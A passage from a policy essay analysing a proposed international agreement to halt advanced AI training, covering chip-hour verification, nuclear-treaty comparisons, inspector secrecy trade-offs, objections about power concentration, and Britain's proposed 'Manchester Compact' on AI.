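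Inspectors can count chips in the same way, but a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. It can switch from permitted to forbidden work within a day, and neither uses it up or leaves a residue. The product is a file that someone can carry out on a portable drive. To account for how chips are used, inspectors would have to count chip-hours and compare the hours available with the hours that the declared work needed.

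Small errors in such a count matter most when the threshold is low. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If inspectors can estimate the hours used only to within 1%, they may miss 720,000 chip-hours. At the speed assumed above, that is enough for 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit. The same error would hide only 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Chip-hour accounting could therefore work fairly well for a high threshold, but for a low one, inspectors would also need methods that recognise training directly.

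The nuclear record is also mixed. Intelligence from member states helped the IAEA uncover undeclared activities in Iran and North Korea. But North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining. Most people still consider the treaty a success. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, so by their own account their agreement would have to do better than the treaty it is modeled on.

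According to a Lawfare article that builds on the Oxford group's research, AI verification is "possible, but it is not trivial". That seems right for large, declared data centres but is probably too optimistic for small hidden clusters and secret research.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Giving inspectors more access increases security risks. An inspector who can read training code could steal a company's best methods, and an accurate map of data centres could be used to choose targets for an attack. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff".

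Technology could ease the problem. Some recent chips can run a test on a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer, though a capable state could probably defeat their security. Rival states could also build and guard a neutral data centre together.

The draft protects secrets unevenly. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away from a training site, and military data centres may get less intrusive checks. But a developer that wants to train a model between the two thresholds must give the technical body access to all its code and training data, and the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French company would therefore expose its methods to the two countries most likely to compete with it. It would be fairer for the technical body to report only whether a training run complied, but the United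 States and China would then have to trust its reports, which the draft deliberately avoids requiring.

### Should governments want this agreement?

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything, which means most respondents put the chance lower. Someone who accepts the 10% figure could still object that a halt may reduce the danger only slightly, while patients wait decades for treatments that better AI might have found. The case for the agreement depends on how much risk it removes, which in turn depends on verification that does not yet exist.

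Another objection is that the agreement would concentrate power. Governments would track researchers and supervise large data centres, and the United States and China could amend the rules without any other member's consent. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse. They may be right, but their argument supports some restraint on developers without showing that two governments should control the rules.

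The provision for military strikes is especially worrying. Members would promise not to treat a measured attack on their data centres as a provocation. It is hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep that promise after another had bombed a data centre on its territory.

A milder treaty would avoid some of these drawbacks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a computing threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, security and management. Development could continue unless a network of national safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable and ordered a pause. Scher and colleagues would object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the pause might come too late. That is a strong objection, but a milder treaty with a high threshold would be far easier to verify, and governments could use it to build the register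 and train the inspectors that a halt would require.

### The Manchester Compact

Scher and colleagues also suggest starting small, with joint declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. A British proposal could become such a start. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, and four guardrails:

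- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement sets no limit on training or chips and no penalty. Most of its demands on developers resemble those in the accord and existing laws. It could still have a wider reach, because both the United States and China belong to the G20. Taiwan is not a member, so a later agreement on chips would need a separate arrangement with it, perhaps like the one under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

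Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If these include a duty to report large training runs, governments could begin to compare the reports with what they know about chips and electricity. Governments could not check the first guardrail that way. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, current techniques are not reliable enough to prove to another party what is going on inside a model.
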